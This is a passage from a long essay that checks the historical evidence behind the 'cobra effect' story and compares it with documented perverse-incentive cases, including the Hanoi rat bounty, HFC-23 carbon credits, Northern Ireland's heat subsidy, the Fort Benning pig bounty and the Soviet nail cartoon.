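Some writers also added numbers. Mehrotra said that the release worsened the cobra menace "by a few orders of magnitude", and Sketchplanations' *The cobra effect*, a popular illustrated explainer, uses the same phrase. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so "a few" should mean roughly a thousandfold. If Delhi started with 100 cobras per square mile, a tenth of Nicholson's estimate for Bangalore, a thousandfold increase would give it 100,000 per square mile, or one for every 26 square metres, about the size of a large living room. The number is smaller in a retelling in the Sun Journal, an American newspaper, where the breeders are left with "hundreds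 of worthless snakes". Its writer admits finding no first-hand documentation.

The release of the snakes matters more than any of these details because it is how the bounty makes the problem worse. While breeders keep their cobras in baskets and kill them for the reward, the government wastes money, but the public is in no more danger than before. Without the release, the story is about fraud and isn't a cobra effect in the strict sense.

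The release of the snakes is also the least convincing part of the story. Mehrotra treats it as obvious that people with no market for their cobras would let them go. Consequences' *Delhi's British government paid for dead cobras to cut…*, a newsletter that tells the whole story as fact, says the breeders wanted to save the cost of feeding and housing them. But killing the snakes would have saved the same money without leaving the breeders to live among them, and these people had supposedly been killing cobras for a living. There was no hurry either, if Fayrer was right that a captive cobra can go for weeks or months without food. A few releases are plausible, since some people in Bangalore brought in live snakes because they objected to killing them, but it is much harder to see why breeders across a city would all have chosen the more dangerous way to get rid of their stock.

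### The dispute over the name

The Friends of Snakes Society wants people to stop saying "cobra effect" or to redefine it as a textbook case of how misinformation spreads. It objects that the story is false and caricatures Indians as "cunning opportunists". It also considers the term unnecessary, because "perverse incentive", "incentive trap", "policy backfire" and "unintended consequence" describe the same principle.

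People who keep telling the story tend to answer doubts about it by saying that its truth isn't the point. Farnam Street's *incentives gone wrong* says the tale "may be apocryphal, but it instructs so wonderfully" that it bears repeating. A Learning Day's *The Cobra effect* (2021) concedes that nobody is sure whether it happened but calls it a great reminder of the power of perverse incentives. Unintended Consequences' *The Cobra Effect Redesigned (Examples & Antidotes)* describes a search for original documents that found none and concludes that the episode never happened, but still uses the name.

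This is a sound defence of the name but a much weaker defence of the story. People talk about an Achilles heel without believing in Achilles, and a term for a type of policy failure can be useful whatever happened in Delhi. But if the bounty never backfired, the story is no reminder of how powerful incentives are. It shows only that somebody could imagine incentives backfiring, so the claim that the effect is real has to rest on other cases.

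The comparison with Achilles is also imperfect, because everyone knows that Achilles is a legend, whereas many people learn the cobra story as history. In the first week of October 2021, Wikipedia's *Perverse incentive* described the episode as "possibly ahistorical". That same week *The Cobra Effect* (2021), a page from the American public radio station WCBE, stated without any caveat that the government in British India had offered an incentive that backfired. The name keeps the story in circulation, because anyone who uses it will sooner or later have to explain the cobras. A commenter on Boing Boing reasonably suggested either saying plainly that the story is undocumented or telling the verified one about rats in Vietnam.

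The charge of caricature is strongest against the Victorian versions. The "wily Hindoo" of the Driffield Times was a racial stereotype, and Friends of Snakes Society argues that the whole rumour came out of such attitudes. But Twain also accused Americans of farming wolves and Australians of farming rabbits for government bounties, and his word for such a cheat was "patriot". Colonial writers evidently suspected other peoples, not only Indians, of farming whatever the government paid for.

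Modern tellers mostly make fun of the government. Historic UK mocks British officials who felt that they "must Do Something Stiff-Upper-Lipped". On the podcast, Levitt sided with the breeders. He doubted that he would have been clever enough to think of breeding the animals himself, but hoped he would have had the sense to copy a neighbour who did. This answers the complaint about malice. The more basic objection is that the story accuses the people of a real city of a fraud that nobody has shown they committed, and this still applies when the teller admires them for it.

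In *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, Ayesha Le Breton (2024) notes that economists and business writers took up the cobra story despite the lack of evidence, and argues that we can learn something from this about "the stories we choose to believe". Debroy calls it a wonderful story but doubts that it happened. He gives the usual moral, which is that governments should intervene only when absolutely necessary. The story suits people who already hold that view, because officials meddle, ordinary people outwit them and everyone ends up worse off. This helps explain how it spread so far without anybody asking for a source, but it doesn't show whether the story is true, because people also enjoy repeating true stories that suit them.

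In its strict sense, "cobra effect" means that a payment enlarges the problem it targets, and none of the four substitutes has that meaning. A perverse incentive may only waste money, a policy can backfire without paying anyone, and an "unintended consequence" can be a good one. But many writers now use the term more loosely. Lucas and Fuller apply it to any government effort that makes a problem worse, and Le Breton applies it to any solution that does. For people who use it that loosely, "policy backfire" would do just as well.

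Anyone who wants to keep the narrow meaning could use a different name. Michael Vann, the historian who found the Hanoi records, said on the same podcast that made the cobras famous that he was "pushing for the rat effect, in lieu of the cobra effect". That name would refer to a case documented in an archive instead of a story that has not been traced to a source. It would do less to address the complaint of caricature, since the story would still be about colonial subjects gaming a bounty and outwitting their rulers, in this case Vietnamese subjects and French rulers.

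## The Hanoi rat bounty of 1902

Vann came across the Hanoi case in the spring of 1995, when he was a doctoral student reading tax documents and road-building records at the French colonial archives in Aix-en-Provence for a history of Hanoi. In Gilbert's *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018), he recalls that he was bored, found an index card marked "destruction of animals in the city" and ordered the file to entertain himself for an afternoon. It contained daily totals of dead rats from 1902. He told the story in his 1999 dissertation, in the article *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003), and in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* (2018), a history in comic form made with the illustrator Liz Clarke.

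The book also contains translated documents and historical essays, but readers should be careful about quoting the comic itself. Two French gentlemen comment on events in it, and Vann explains in *Confessions of a Rogue Historian*, an essay about writing the book, that he invented their dialogue.

### New sewers and the plague

France ruled Hanoi from 1883 to 1954 and rebuilt much of it. In Franceschini's *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, a 2020 interview that shares its title with the book, Vann describes the sewers and freshwater system the French built in the 1890s. French villas got running water and flush toilets. Most Vietnamese and Chinese residents, who were crowded into about a third of the city, still fetched water from public fountains and had little more than gutters for drainage.

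The sewers gave rats food, shelter and safety from predators. Vann believes brown rats arrived from southern China on ships and trains and spread through the pipes. French residents reported rats climbing out of their toilets.

This was alarming as well as unpleasant, because scientists had recently linked rats to bubonic plague. A pandemic that began in the Chinese province of Yunnan in 1855 had reached Canton and Hong Kong in the 1890s. Alexandre Yersin, a Swiss-born French researcher, identified the plague bacillus in Hong Kong, and in 1898 his colleague Paul-Louis Simond, working in British India, found that rats and their fleas help spread it. British scientists were slow to accept Simond's finding, but it had more influence in Hanoi, partly because the governor-general had ordered Yersin there in 1902 to found a medical school.

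Vann's accounts differ on whether plague had reached the city before the rat campaign began. In his essay, it had arrived and killed people in both the Asian and French neighbourhoods. In the interview with Gilbert, officials were trying to kill the rats because they feared plague would come from China. Without knowing how much plague there was beforehand, nobody can say whether the campaign made it worse.

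### From sewer workers to a payment for tails

According to Vann's essay, the city first made its own employees kill the rats, but these skilled workers soon refused such a disgusting job. Vann told Franceschini that they went on strike. The authorities then offered a bounty for every dead rat brought to city hall. Hundreds of carcasses arrived, possibly carrying infected fleas, so officials quickly announced that they wanted only the tails. Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, based on a talk and interview that Vann gave in Hanoi, gives the rate as one cent a tail, though he has also spoken loosely of "a few cents".

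Officials had a sensible reason for asking for tails instead of whole rats. A heap of possibly infected bodies in the middle of the city could have caused the epidemic they were trying to prevent. But a tail doesn't prove that a rat is dead. Officials could have kept the better proof by collecting and burning the bodies outside the centre, although the people handling them would still have been exposed to fleas.

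The accounts disagree about when the public could first claim the reward. In Vann's essay, people exchanged tails for it from April into July, and on one day they handed in more than 20,000. In Saigoneer's interview article, hired squads of rat-catchers did the killing at first, and the city extended the payment to everyone only after the squads' kills peaked at 20,114 rats on 12 June. Another Saigoneer article, *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*, follows a piece in the online travel magazine Atlas Obscura and puts the peak at 20,112 rats on 21 June.

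Vann's own essay and his 2018 and 2020 interviews favour April as the start of the public bounty. In both interviews he says that officials discovered the cheating about three months after they began paying for tails, so if they discovered it in July, payments began in April. The later date in Saigoneer is the reporter's paraphrase. It may still be partly right, since the city could have paid hired hunters by the rat before it paid everybody else, and a short retelling could easily merge the two stages.

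The exact peak can't be settled the same way, because Vann says in these texts only that it was over 20,000. The two figures differ by only two rats, which hardly matters. One of the two dates, the 12th or the 21st, is probably a copying error, since the digits are reversed.

Who handed in the rats that day matters more. If Vann's essay has the order right, the record total counts tails, some of which may have come from living animals. If the Saigoneer order is right, hired hunters killed those 20,114 rats before the public could claim anything, and the cheating happened in the last few weeks of the scheme. A writer who uses the record day to show how badly the bounty went wrong may therefore be citing a day before the cheating began.

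### The daily totals

Vann told Gilbert that the file held 100 to 120 sheets, dating from about March or April 1902 to July. He told Franceschini that it held about a hundred identical forms, beginning in April, which recorded the number of rats killed in the city's first and second districts. April through July is 122 days, so the file probably contains a form for nearly every day of the campaign.

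The first day's total was about 500 rats, followed by 700 and then 1,000. Totals between 7,000 and 14,000 later became common. After the peak, the numbers fell to a few thousand, then a few hundred, then a few dozen, and the total on the last page was zero.

The contents list of Vann and Clarke's book includes a translated document called "Destruction des animaux, Hanoi-Ville" under the name of the Commissaire Central, presumably the head of the city's police. Vann told Franceschini that people delivered the tails to the police station, so the totals seem to come from the office that received the tails, which makes them far better evidence than anything behind the Delhi story.

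They are only totals, and Vann says the file contained almost nothing to explain them, so he could not have learned about a bounty or fraud from it. He reconstructed the policy over several years from other files, memoirs and medical records in Aix, Marseille, Paris and Hanoi. The documents in the book include Claude Bourrin's memoir of Indochina between 1898 and 1908, a report by a Dr Le Roy des Barres on deaths in Hanoi in 1903, and two medical histories of plague in the colony.

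Vann does not fully trust the figures either. He told Franceschini that colonial statistics of every kind, including the daily count of dead rats, were "really a best guess". A police clerk faced with several thousand tails may well have estimated, so a total such as 20,114 is probably less exact than it looks. But even a large error would leave hundreds of thousands of tails or carcasses. The first of the five claims, that the scheme existed in the place the story names, is much better supported for Hanoi than for Delhi.

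### Tailless rats, farms and smugglers

According to Vann's essay, an official reported in July seeing a rat with no tail in the suburbs. Later accounts describe more than one. Vann told Gilbert about "rats running around with no tails", and in Saigoneer's retelling of the Atlas Obscura piece, the tailless rats are "proliferating" on the outskirts of the capital.

A single tailless rat would be weak evidence of fraud, because a rat can lose its tail to a trap or a cat. But the official had good reason to be suspicious, since the city had been paying for thousands of severed tails a day. The investigations that followed provide stronger evidence. Vann writes that they revealed rat farms and a regional smuggling network. He told Gilbert that the farms were in suburban villages, where locals raised rats for their tails. Now I Know's *The Worst Way to Calm the Rat Population?* quotes Atlas Obscura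 as saying that health inspectors found the farms.

It is harder to find out which documents support this. In his essay and these interviews, Vann doesn't name the official who saw the rat or the people who investigated the farms, or give a village, date or number of animals for any farm. None of the titles in the book's list of translated documents mentions fraud, although the medical histories, by Ortholan and by Gaide and Bodet, would be natural places to describe it. The notes to Vann's 2003 article are a good place to start checking the evidence for the farms. Until someone does that, most readers are relying on a professional historian's summary of the files, which is respectable evidence but less direct than an inspector's report.

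The French official's story of cheating in Hanoi deserves more trust than the British official's story of cheating in India. The French official reported something he had seen himself, and others then went to look and reported finding rat farms, whereas officials in Bombay had only rumours and predictions. Both stories still call for some scepticism, because both men worked for colonial governments that thought poorly of the people they ruled.

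The officials' interests also differed. In Bombay the rumour helped to justify low rewards. The French authorities had been treating the large number of tails as a success, and were embarrassed to learn that they had been paying for live rats. Their embarrassment makes the report somewhat more believable. However, once the rats had failed to disappear, officials could also protect themselves by blaming dishonest villagers instead of the design of their own scheme.

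On balance, the second claim, that people gamed the bounty, is well supported. The third, that they did so on a large scale, is much less certain, because Vann describes a region-wide trade but does not estimate what share of the tails came from cheats.

Farms probably supplied only a small part of the total. According to Saigoneer, a pair of rats can produce 35 to 70 offspring a year, or roughly one every five to ten days. Farmers would have needed 50,000 to 100,000 breeding pairs to supply 10,000 tails a day. They had only about three months to build up their stock, and inspectors would surely have noticed farms on that scale much sooner.

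Most of the tails must therefore have come from wild rats, and catchers undoubtedly killed many of them. On 9 June the Resident-Superior of Tonkin, the senior French official in northern Vietnam, reported complaints from French residents who kept meeting rat-catchers climbing out of manholes, covered in filth and carrying hundreds of dead rats. These residents wanted the campaign out of their streets, so they had no reason to exaggerate its success.

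The smuggling is the most ambiguous part of the evidence. In his essay Vann writes of a network "bringing rats to Hanoi", but he told Gilbert that the traders trafficked rats around Tonkin to bring the tails to the city. A trader who understood the rules would have brought only tails, which are lighter and safer to carry. In that case the city was paying for rats that had never lived in Hanoi, much like the distant cobras that Nicholson worried about in Bangalore, and the trade did not change the number of rats in its sewers. Live rats from the countryside would have been dangerous, because some could have escaped in the city or carried infected fleas into it.

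The fourth claim is that the payer discovered the gaming and cancelled the scheme because of it. Vann says so, and the timing supports him, since the official reported the tailless rat in July and the daily totals fell to zero the same month. The sudden collapse also looks like people cashing in their last tails after an announcement. If catchers had been running out of rats, the totals would probably have declined over weeks. But a strike could have caused a similar collapse, and Vann doesn't quote an order giving the reason for the cancellation.

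### The number of rats and the later plague

Popular accounts usually say that Hanoi ended up with more rats than before. Neatorama's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre of 1902 Did Not Go as Planned* (2017) says that however many bounties the government paid, "the rats only multiplied". According to Now I Know, the plan "just led to more rats".

Vann is more careful in his essay, where he writes only that people who cut off tails were allowing the rats to reproduce. He came closer to the popular ending when he told Saigoneer that the French were furious to be spending money on something that was "actually increasing the number of rats in Hanoi". He may have been describing what the officials believed, but they had no census of rats, only counts of those presumed dead.

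The best-known trick, cutting off the tail and releasing the rat, does not by itself increase the number of rats. Suppose a sewer holds 1,000 rats and a catcher takes the tails of 100. If he kills those rats, 900 remain, but if he releases them, there are still 1,000, the same as without a bounty. The city has then wasted a hundred cents and may believe it is safer than it is.

Retellings often add that catchers released the rats to breed and provide more tails. This makes sense for someone who has a sewer or a village to himself. But anybody in Hanoi could claim the bounty, so other people would have caught most of the young, and the man who spared the mother would have earned very little from them. Many catchers may have let rats go simply because killing them after taking the tail was extra work for no extra money.

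Farmed rats, like farmed cobras, add to the public's problem only if they get out. Vann told Franceschini that people were farming rats, cutting off their tails and then letting them go to breed. If farmers did this with large numbers of rats, Hanoi had a cobra effect in the strict sense. But a farmer had good reason to keep his breeding stock, and he could have killed the young once he had their tails. The bounty would have left the city with more rats overall only if more farmed rats were released or escaped than honest catchers killed, and nobody has figures for either.

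The evidence that the bounty worsened the plague is weaker still. Saigoneer ends its retelling with an outbreak in 1906 that killed at least 263 people, most of them Vietnamese, and attributes it to "the infected rat population". Rats may have caused the outbreak without the bounty having contributed. The scheme had been over for four years, which is longer than most rats live, and ships and trains could have brought infected rats to the city in that time. Vann mentions a series of outbreaks after the city abandoned the bounty, but he doesn't blame the bounty for them.

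The fifth claim, that the problem ended worse than it began, is therefore unproven for Hanoi, as it is for Delhi. This complicates Vann's campaign to replace "cobra effect" with "rat effect", in which he argues that the Hanoi case can be proved and the Delhi story cannot. He is right about the scheme and, on the evidence he reports, about the fraud. But the perverse incentive he documents may or may not have been a cobra effect in the strict sense. The Hanoi bounty was real and the rat farms probably were too, but people would still use "rat effect" to mean an increase that nobody measured.

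### The bounty as resistance to colonial rule

Vann sees the episode as mainly about power, and told Gilbert that it was a story of the Vietnamese outsmarting and resisting the colonial state. The French had designed Hanoi to look orderly and permanent, yet villagers ran a black market in rats around it for months without the authorities noticing. Vann was studying the colonial state's power when he found what he described to Saigoneer as a "low-tech Vietnamese way to mess and tweak the system".

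His point about the weakness of the state doesn't depend on the villagers' motives. If his account of the farms and smuggling is right, the French did not know what was going on just outside their own capital. It is harder to show that the cheats meant to resist. Historians use the term "everyday resistance" for small acts of evasion by people who can't safely rebel, and cheating a colonial bounty could qualify. But a villager who only wanted the money would have done the same thing, just as Twain expected Americans to raise wolves for a bounty from their own government.

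This is hard to resolve because French officials wrote most of the surviving sources. Vann drew on Vietnamese nationalist poems for the Vietnamese view, but the one that Saigoneer prints is about a rickshaw driver. The sewer workers' refusal is better evidence of defiance because they turned down a direct order, although they may have objected to the filth more than to French rule.

The Friends of Snakes Society sees the suspicions about snakes as a slur on Indians, while Vann sees ingenuity and resistance in the similar reports about rats. Either interpretation could be right about the attitudes involved, but neither helps to establish whether the breeding took place. The inspectors' findings matter far more to that question.

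The evidence of resistance to the measures that replaced the bounty is much clearer. The authorities quarantined people they suspected of having plague, burned victims' homes and seized the bodies of the dead. In one case, Vann told Saigoneer, they surrounded a house with a pit of lye and set the house on fire, and burning rats ran out. Police reports describe residents' anger that they could not properly honour their ancestors once the French had taken and burned the bodies, and that the French did not burn their own houses when plague struck them. People demonstrated across the city.

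## Other documented payments that increased what they were meant to reduce

The French in Hanoi counted rat tails, but there are no counts of the rats that remained. Some later schemes have better records, because someone had to meter the output before paying for it or was already studying the problem. These records sometimes make it possible to test whether a payment worsened the problem it was meant to reduce, which the evidence from Delhi and Hanoi does not settle.

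### Credits for destroying HFC-23

Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant, produce a waste gas called HFC-23. A tonne of it warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010), a briefing by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch. Burning the gas is fairly cheap. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a factory in a developing country could burn its HFC-23 and earn one credit for each equivalent tonne of carbon dioxide. Industrialised countries could use the credits towards their own targets. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did not run this scheme, though some retellings say it did; the panel only reviews climate science.

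The credits depended on how much HFC-23 a factory destroyed, and therefore on how much it made. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and 300 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste, a rate of 3%. Burning the waste earns it 3.51 million credits. If its engineers cut the rate to 1.5%, the factory loses half its credits, although preventing the gas is at least as good for the climate as burning it. The factory can earn more by making more refrigerant or by producing more HFC-23 per tonne of refrigerant, up to whatever limit the rules set.

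The credits were worth enough to change the most profitable way to run a factory. Carbon Market Watch put the profits from credits at up to five times the profits from selling the refrigerant. SourceWatch's *Clean Development Mechanism and HFC-23 destruction* cites a December 2006 New York Times report that a $5 million incinerator at a factory in the Chinese city of Quzhou would earn about $500 million in credits.

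Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, used data from the registered projects to compare periods when factories could claim credits with periods when they couldn't. The factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when it earned them nothing, and the crediting rules appeared to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made. This is much better evidence than a sighting of tailless rats, because it compares the same kind of factory with and without the payment. It is hard to see why demand for refrigerant would follow the credit rules, though growing demand could explain a rise over several years.

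The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA 2010), another campaign group, similarly reported that annual production at several factories matched the amount eligible for credits, whereas it had been lower or more variable before the credits began. The World Bank, which had invested in these credits, defended the rules and rejected the evidence.

Neither the campaigners nor the Bank was neutral, but the officials who ran the mechanism ended up closer to the campaigners' position. Carbon Market Watch (2011) reported that the mechanism's methodology panel investigated and confirmed major loopholes, and that its board suspended the crediting method in 2010. Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM: a comment*, called Schneider's evidence compelling. In June 2011 the European Commission banned the use of HFC-23 credits in the EU's carbon market, starting in 2013.

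It is less clear that the scheme increased emissions. The factories burned the extra HFC-23, so making more of it didn't necessarily put more into the air. The harm came mainly through the credits. When a factory sold a credit for gas it had made only to burn, the buyer could emit another tonne of carbon dioxide with no real cut elsewhere to offset it. The extra HCFC-22 was also a greenhouse gas, 1,810 times as potent as carbon dioxide.

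But the rules were conservative in other ways, and factories also made some reductions for which they received no credits. Those uncredited reductions may have nearly offset the excess credits, so the Clean Development Mechanism's HFC-23 projects may have had little net effect on emissions.

Russia provides a clearer case. Chemical plants there earned credits through Joint Implementation, another Kyoto scheme, for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, an even more potent gas. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, found that all of these projects increased their waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits by producing more of it. At one plant, KCKK Polymer in the Kirov region, waste gas rose dramatically between 2008 and 2013, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased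 Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

Sales of the main product did not grow to match the increase in waste, according to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015). The plants were producing more waste for each tonne of product. Schneider estimated that four Russian plants had issued 28 to 33 million excess credits since 2011, each of which would have let someone else emit a tonne of carbon dioxide.

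Schneider and Kollmuss disclose that Schneider sat on the board of the Clean Development Mechanism, which might have given him a reason to criticise a related scheme. However, his 2011 paper had criticised the Clean Development Mechanism on the same grounds.

### Northern Ireland's Renewable Heat Incentive

Northern Ireland's government paid businesses more for renewable heat than the fuel cost them. From November 2012, it promised them 20 years of payments for each unit of heat they produced from renewable sources, usually by burning wood pellets in a boiler. For a common size of boiler, the subsidy started at 5.9 pence per kilowatt-hour, while the government's consultants had put the cost of fuel at 4.39 pence.

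A 99-kilowatt boiler that runs all year produces about 867,000 kilowatt-hours of heat. If it wastes 15% of the energy in its fuel, the fuel costs about 5.2 pence per kilowatt-hour of heat, and the owner still makes roughly £6,400 a year before maintenance, whether or not anybody needs the heat. The equivalent scheme in Great Britain limited the problem by paying a much lower rate once a boiler had run for 1,314 hours in a year, or 15% of the time, but Northern Ireland left that limit out of its scheme.

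A public inquiry chaired by Sir Patrick Coghlin, a retired judge, reported in March 2020. It found a long series of failures by officials and ministers, who had not properly understood the scheme and had missed chances to correct it, but it did not find that corruption was the cause. One warning came in 2013 from Janette O'Hagan, a businesswoman who sold heating controls, who told the department that the scheme gave firms no reason to save energy. She had a commercial interest in the matter, but her work also put her in a good position to notice that customers no longer wanted the controls.

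The department reduced the payments for heavy use of new boilers in November 2015, after a rush of applications from businesses trying to apply before the cut, and closed the scheme to new applicants in February 2016. In January 2017 the dispute over the scheme brought down Northern Ireland's power-sharing government, which did not return until 2020. Some retellings wrongly date the scheme itself to 2017.

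It is hard to say how much of the heat was wasted. The best-known example, a farmer heating an empty shed, comes from an anonymous tip-off, and a business that left its heating on for longer may not have broken any rules. At the end of 2016, Northern Ireland's taxpayers were expected to lose £490 million, but this forecast covered many years, and the government later cut the payments sharply.

The scheme was meant to replace fossil fuels with renewable heat. A pellet boiler in an empty shed adds to the total of renewable heat but replaces no oil, so the government was paying for a proxy. The extra burning wasted wood and money and probably caused some pollution. That is a perverse incentive, but it is a cobra effect in the strict sense only if Northern Ireland's emissions were higher than they would have been without the scheme. The cost of the subsidy doesn't show whether they were.

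### The Fort Benning pig bounty

Fort Benning, a US Army training base in Georgia, paid $25 for each pig's tail from June 2007 and raised this to $40 in January 2008, after hunters complained about the price of fuel, according to *Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities* (Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams, 2017). Retellings usually say that the Army paid $40 for every tail. Fox News reported that rate while the scheme was running, and Unintended Consequences repeats it as if it had applied throughout.

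The base wanted to eliminate its wild pigs because they were eating protected species, such as gopher tortoises, and interfering with military training. During the study, hunters reported killing 1,138 pigs, for which the base paid $35,950 in bounties. Traps and bait brought the total cost to $57,296. If the base paid for every pig at one of the two rates, it bought 638 tails at $25 and 500 at $40. In that case, hunters delivered 44% of the tails in roughly the last two months, possibly because of the higher price.

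Deer and pig hunters had already been shooting an average of 939 pigs a year on the base without a bounty, and the population had stayed fairly stable. The Army may therefore have paid for many pigs that hunters would have shot anyway.

Ditchkoff and colleagues were already monitoring pigs with automatic cameras in two parts of the base. Hunters could use bait, traps and night shooting in the southern area but not in the northern one.

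| Camera surveys | South, first | South, last | North, first | North, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs per square kilometre | 1.52 | 3.52 | 1.58 | 1.95 |
| Young pigs per adult female | 1.06 | 3.38 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

The rise of about 130% in the south is too large to be sampling error. The 23% rise in the north may not be real, since the margins of error for the two estimates overlap widely. But the southern figure partly reflects a low starting point. An earlier study had estimated 2.74 pigs per square kilometre there in 2006, and the final density was about 28% above that.

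Ditchkoff and colleagues suggest that the scheme fed the pigs. To attract them, participants spread 40 tons of corn and 30 tons of kitchen waste around the base, except in the northern area. This fits the difference in density between the two areas, but it fits less well with the number of young per female, which almost tripled in the north as well. Both areas had an unusually good acorn crop that autumn, and a severe drought was easing, so the pigs might have bred well without the bait. The bait may also have drawn some pigs into the south from neighbouring land. The study had no area without a bounty, so it can't separate these causes, and it presents the effect of the bait as a hypothesis.

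It also suggests that hunters preferred large males as trophies. Killing males does little to slow breeding because the remaining males can mate with many females. The evidence for this preference is weak. Hunters killed 35 males and 43 females in the southern area, where the first survey had recorded about two adult males for each adult female. The share of males fell as the study went on, but the numbers killed don't show an obvious preference for males.

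Some accounts also claim that people bought tails from meat processors and sold them to the Army. Retellings cite a 2015 environmental statement by the US Department of Agriculture for these reports. Unintended Consequences says, without giving a source, that people were "faking the hunting", and notes that anyone can order pig tails in bulk online. The study doesn't report any bought tails. The base required hunters to record the sex, weight and location of each pig, which would have made cheating slightly harder, but these details were easy to invent.

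The number of pigs at Fort Benning rose, as the number of cobras does in the Delhi story, but probably because of food and weather. The scheme could fail without anyone cheating. Ditchkoff later told Texas Standard, in *What has four legs, ruins most anything it touches*, that bounties cannot eradicate pigs. He may be right, but one scheme with no comparison area is not enough to prove it.

### Von Koenigswald's skull fragments

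In the 1930s the palaeontologist Ralph von Koenigswald searched for early human fossils in Java, then a Dutch colony. Time reported that he organised local people to collect bones. In *Meeting Prehistoric Man* (1956), von Koenigswald writes that when they found part of a skull at Sangiran in 1937, he offered ten cents for each further piece of it, much more than he paid for an ordinary fossil tooth. He then discovered that the collectors were breaking the larger pieces to have more to sell.

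Retellings exaggerate the damage by describing collectors smashing whole skulls, although in von Koenigswald's account the skull was already in fragments when he made the offer. Some add that villagers burned their remaining skulls in revenge when he stopped paying. They are unlikely to have had many skulls left, since the biographical entry *Von Koenigswald, Gustav Heinrich Ralph* lists only three, all fragmented, among his Sangiran finds of 1937 to 1941. Retellings cite the popular book *Java Man* (2001) for the episode, but it appeared more than sixty years after the event, so the claim about the burning needs an earlier source.

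Von Koenigswald was well placed to know about the breakages because he bought the pieces and could see how they fitted together. But he was the only witness, and he published his account almost twenty years later, as a European describing people who had worked for him in a colony. The story doesn't make him look clever, which makes it slightly more credible. The skull could provide a further check, since a recent break in a fossil usually looks fresher than an old one.

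This case fits the cobra pattern only loosely, because von Koenigswald wasn't paying to reduce anything. He wanted as much of the skull as possible in good condition, but paying for each piece gave people a reason to break it.

### Which case can replace the cobra story

On the five claims that make up a bounty story, the four cases compare as follows.

| Claim | HFC-23 credits | Renewable Heat Incentive | Fort Benning | Von Koenigswald |
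|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scheme existed | Documented | Documented | Documented | His own account |
| People gamed it | Strong evidence from production data | Probably, though some waste was within the rules | Unconfirmed reports | His own account |
| The gaming was large | Yes, including every Russian project | Unknown share of the heat | No evidence | One skull |
| The payer ended it for that reason | Yes for the Clean Development Mechanism | Mainly because of the cost | No evidence | Unclear |
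| The problem ended worse | Probably in Russia, disputed elsewhere | Not established | More pigs, cause uncertain | More breakage |

The Russian plants are the best replacement for the cobra story. They made more waste gas because they were paid to destroy it, and production data show the increase. The excess credits also credibly explain how the extra gas could do harm, which the release of the snakes in the Delhi story does not. However, a speaker has to explain carbon credits first. If the audience only needs an example of people responding to a badly set payment, the Renewable Heat Incentive is easier to tell, as long as the speaker doesn't claim that it increased emissions.

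## The Soviet nail factory and the documented effects of plan targets

The story of the Soviet nail factory has two versions. In the longer one, planners in Moscow set the factory a target for the number of nails, and it makes hundreds of thousands of tiny, useless ones. When the planners change the target to weight, the factory makes nails as heavy as railway spikes. In the shorter version, the factory makes a single giant nail that fulfils the whole plan.

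The longer version is believable, since a factory that can make several sizes of nail might well choose the size that suits its target. The giant nail is hard to take literally, because nail works cut wire into lengths and hammer a head onto each one, and they have no machine that could make a nail the size of a tree trunk. The image probably comes from a cartoon in *Krokodil* ("The Crocodile"), a Soviet satirical magazine first published in 1922.

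### The cartoon in Krokodil

Users of Skeptics Stack Exchange, a website for checking popular claims, have discussed at length whether the factory existed. One contributor posted the cartoon with an English translation of its caption. Another says the cartoon appeared in 1954 on page 5 of Krokodil No. 5, citing "several sources" but naming none.

That reference is plausible. *Crocodile*, a Russian catalogue record from the Presidential Library, dates the 16-page No. 6 of 1953 to 28 February. At that rate of about three issues a month, No. 5 of 1954 would have come out around 20 February. But nobody in the discussion names the artist or quotes the caption in Russian, so both remain unestablished, and the issue number needs checking against the magazine itself. This should be easy for anyone with access to the digitised copies that Etty used for his doctoral study of Krokodil, *The 'School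 for Laughter'* (2016).

In the translated caption, a worker asks who needs this nail. A factory official replies that this is irrelevant, and that the important thing is that "we fulfilled the plan immediately". "Immediately" is odd here, and the original may have been *srazu*, which can also mean "in one go". That meaning better suits a joke about fulfilling a plan with a single nail.

Later writers describe the drawing differently. Paul Craig Roberts, an American economist, recalled two giant cranes holding up the nail while the manager received the Order of Lenin for exceeding his tonnage. Myles Kelleher, in a book on social problems, describes one crane and a proud manager showing off his record output. The caption fits Kelleher's description better, because it has a self-satisfied official and no award ceremony. Roberts may have misremembered the medal or seen another cartoon on the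 same theme.

If the state gives the manager a medal for his nail, the joke is about the whole planning system, whereas without the medal readers can blame one foolish official.

Krokodil's editors had reasons to prefer the milder joke. Pravda, the Communist Party's newspaper, published the magazine, and the 1953 issue had a print run of 350,000. Etty describes the magazine's satire as state-sanctioned and reproduces a 1947 cartoon draft with Stalin's handwritten alterations. Chervyakov, in *«Must strike with laughter»*, calls the magazine a vital part of the propaganda machine.

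Like other satire, the cartoon is evidence that readers recognised the complaint, and the editors of a state-approved magazine had no interest in inventing faults in Soviet industry merely for amusement. Readers also sent in ideas for cartoons, and one that Etty reproduces credits its theme to a man in Saratov. The idea for the nail cartoon could therefore have come from someone who worked in a factory, though there's no evidence that it did.

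The cartoon is much weaker evidence about how common the problem was. Klinova and Trofimov (2020), in *Советский руководитель* ("The Soviet Manager"), sort the bosses in Krokodil between 1953 and 1964 into positive and negative types, so the bad manager was a stock character. The British economist Alec Nove, who wrote a 1958 article on the "success indicators" of Soviet industry, warned that the authorities used publicity selectively, so a burst of criticism might mean only that they had decided to start a campaign or discredit a minister.

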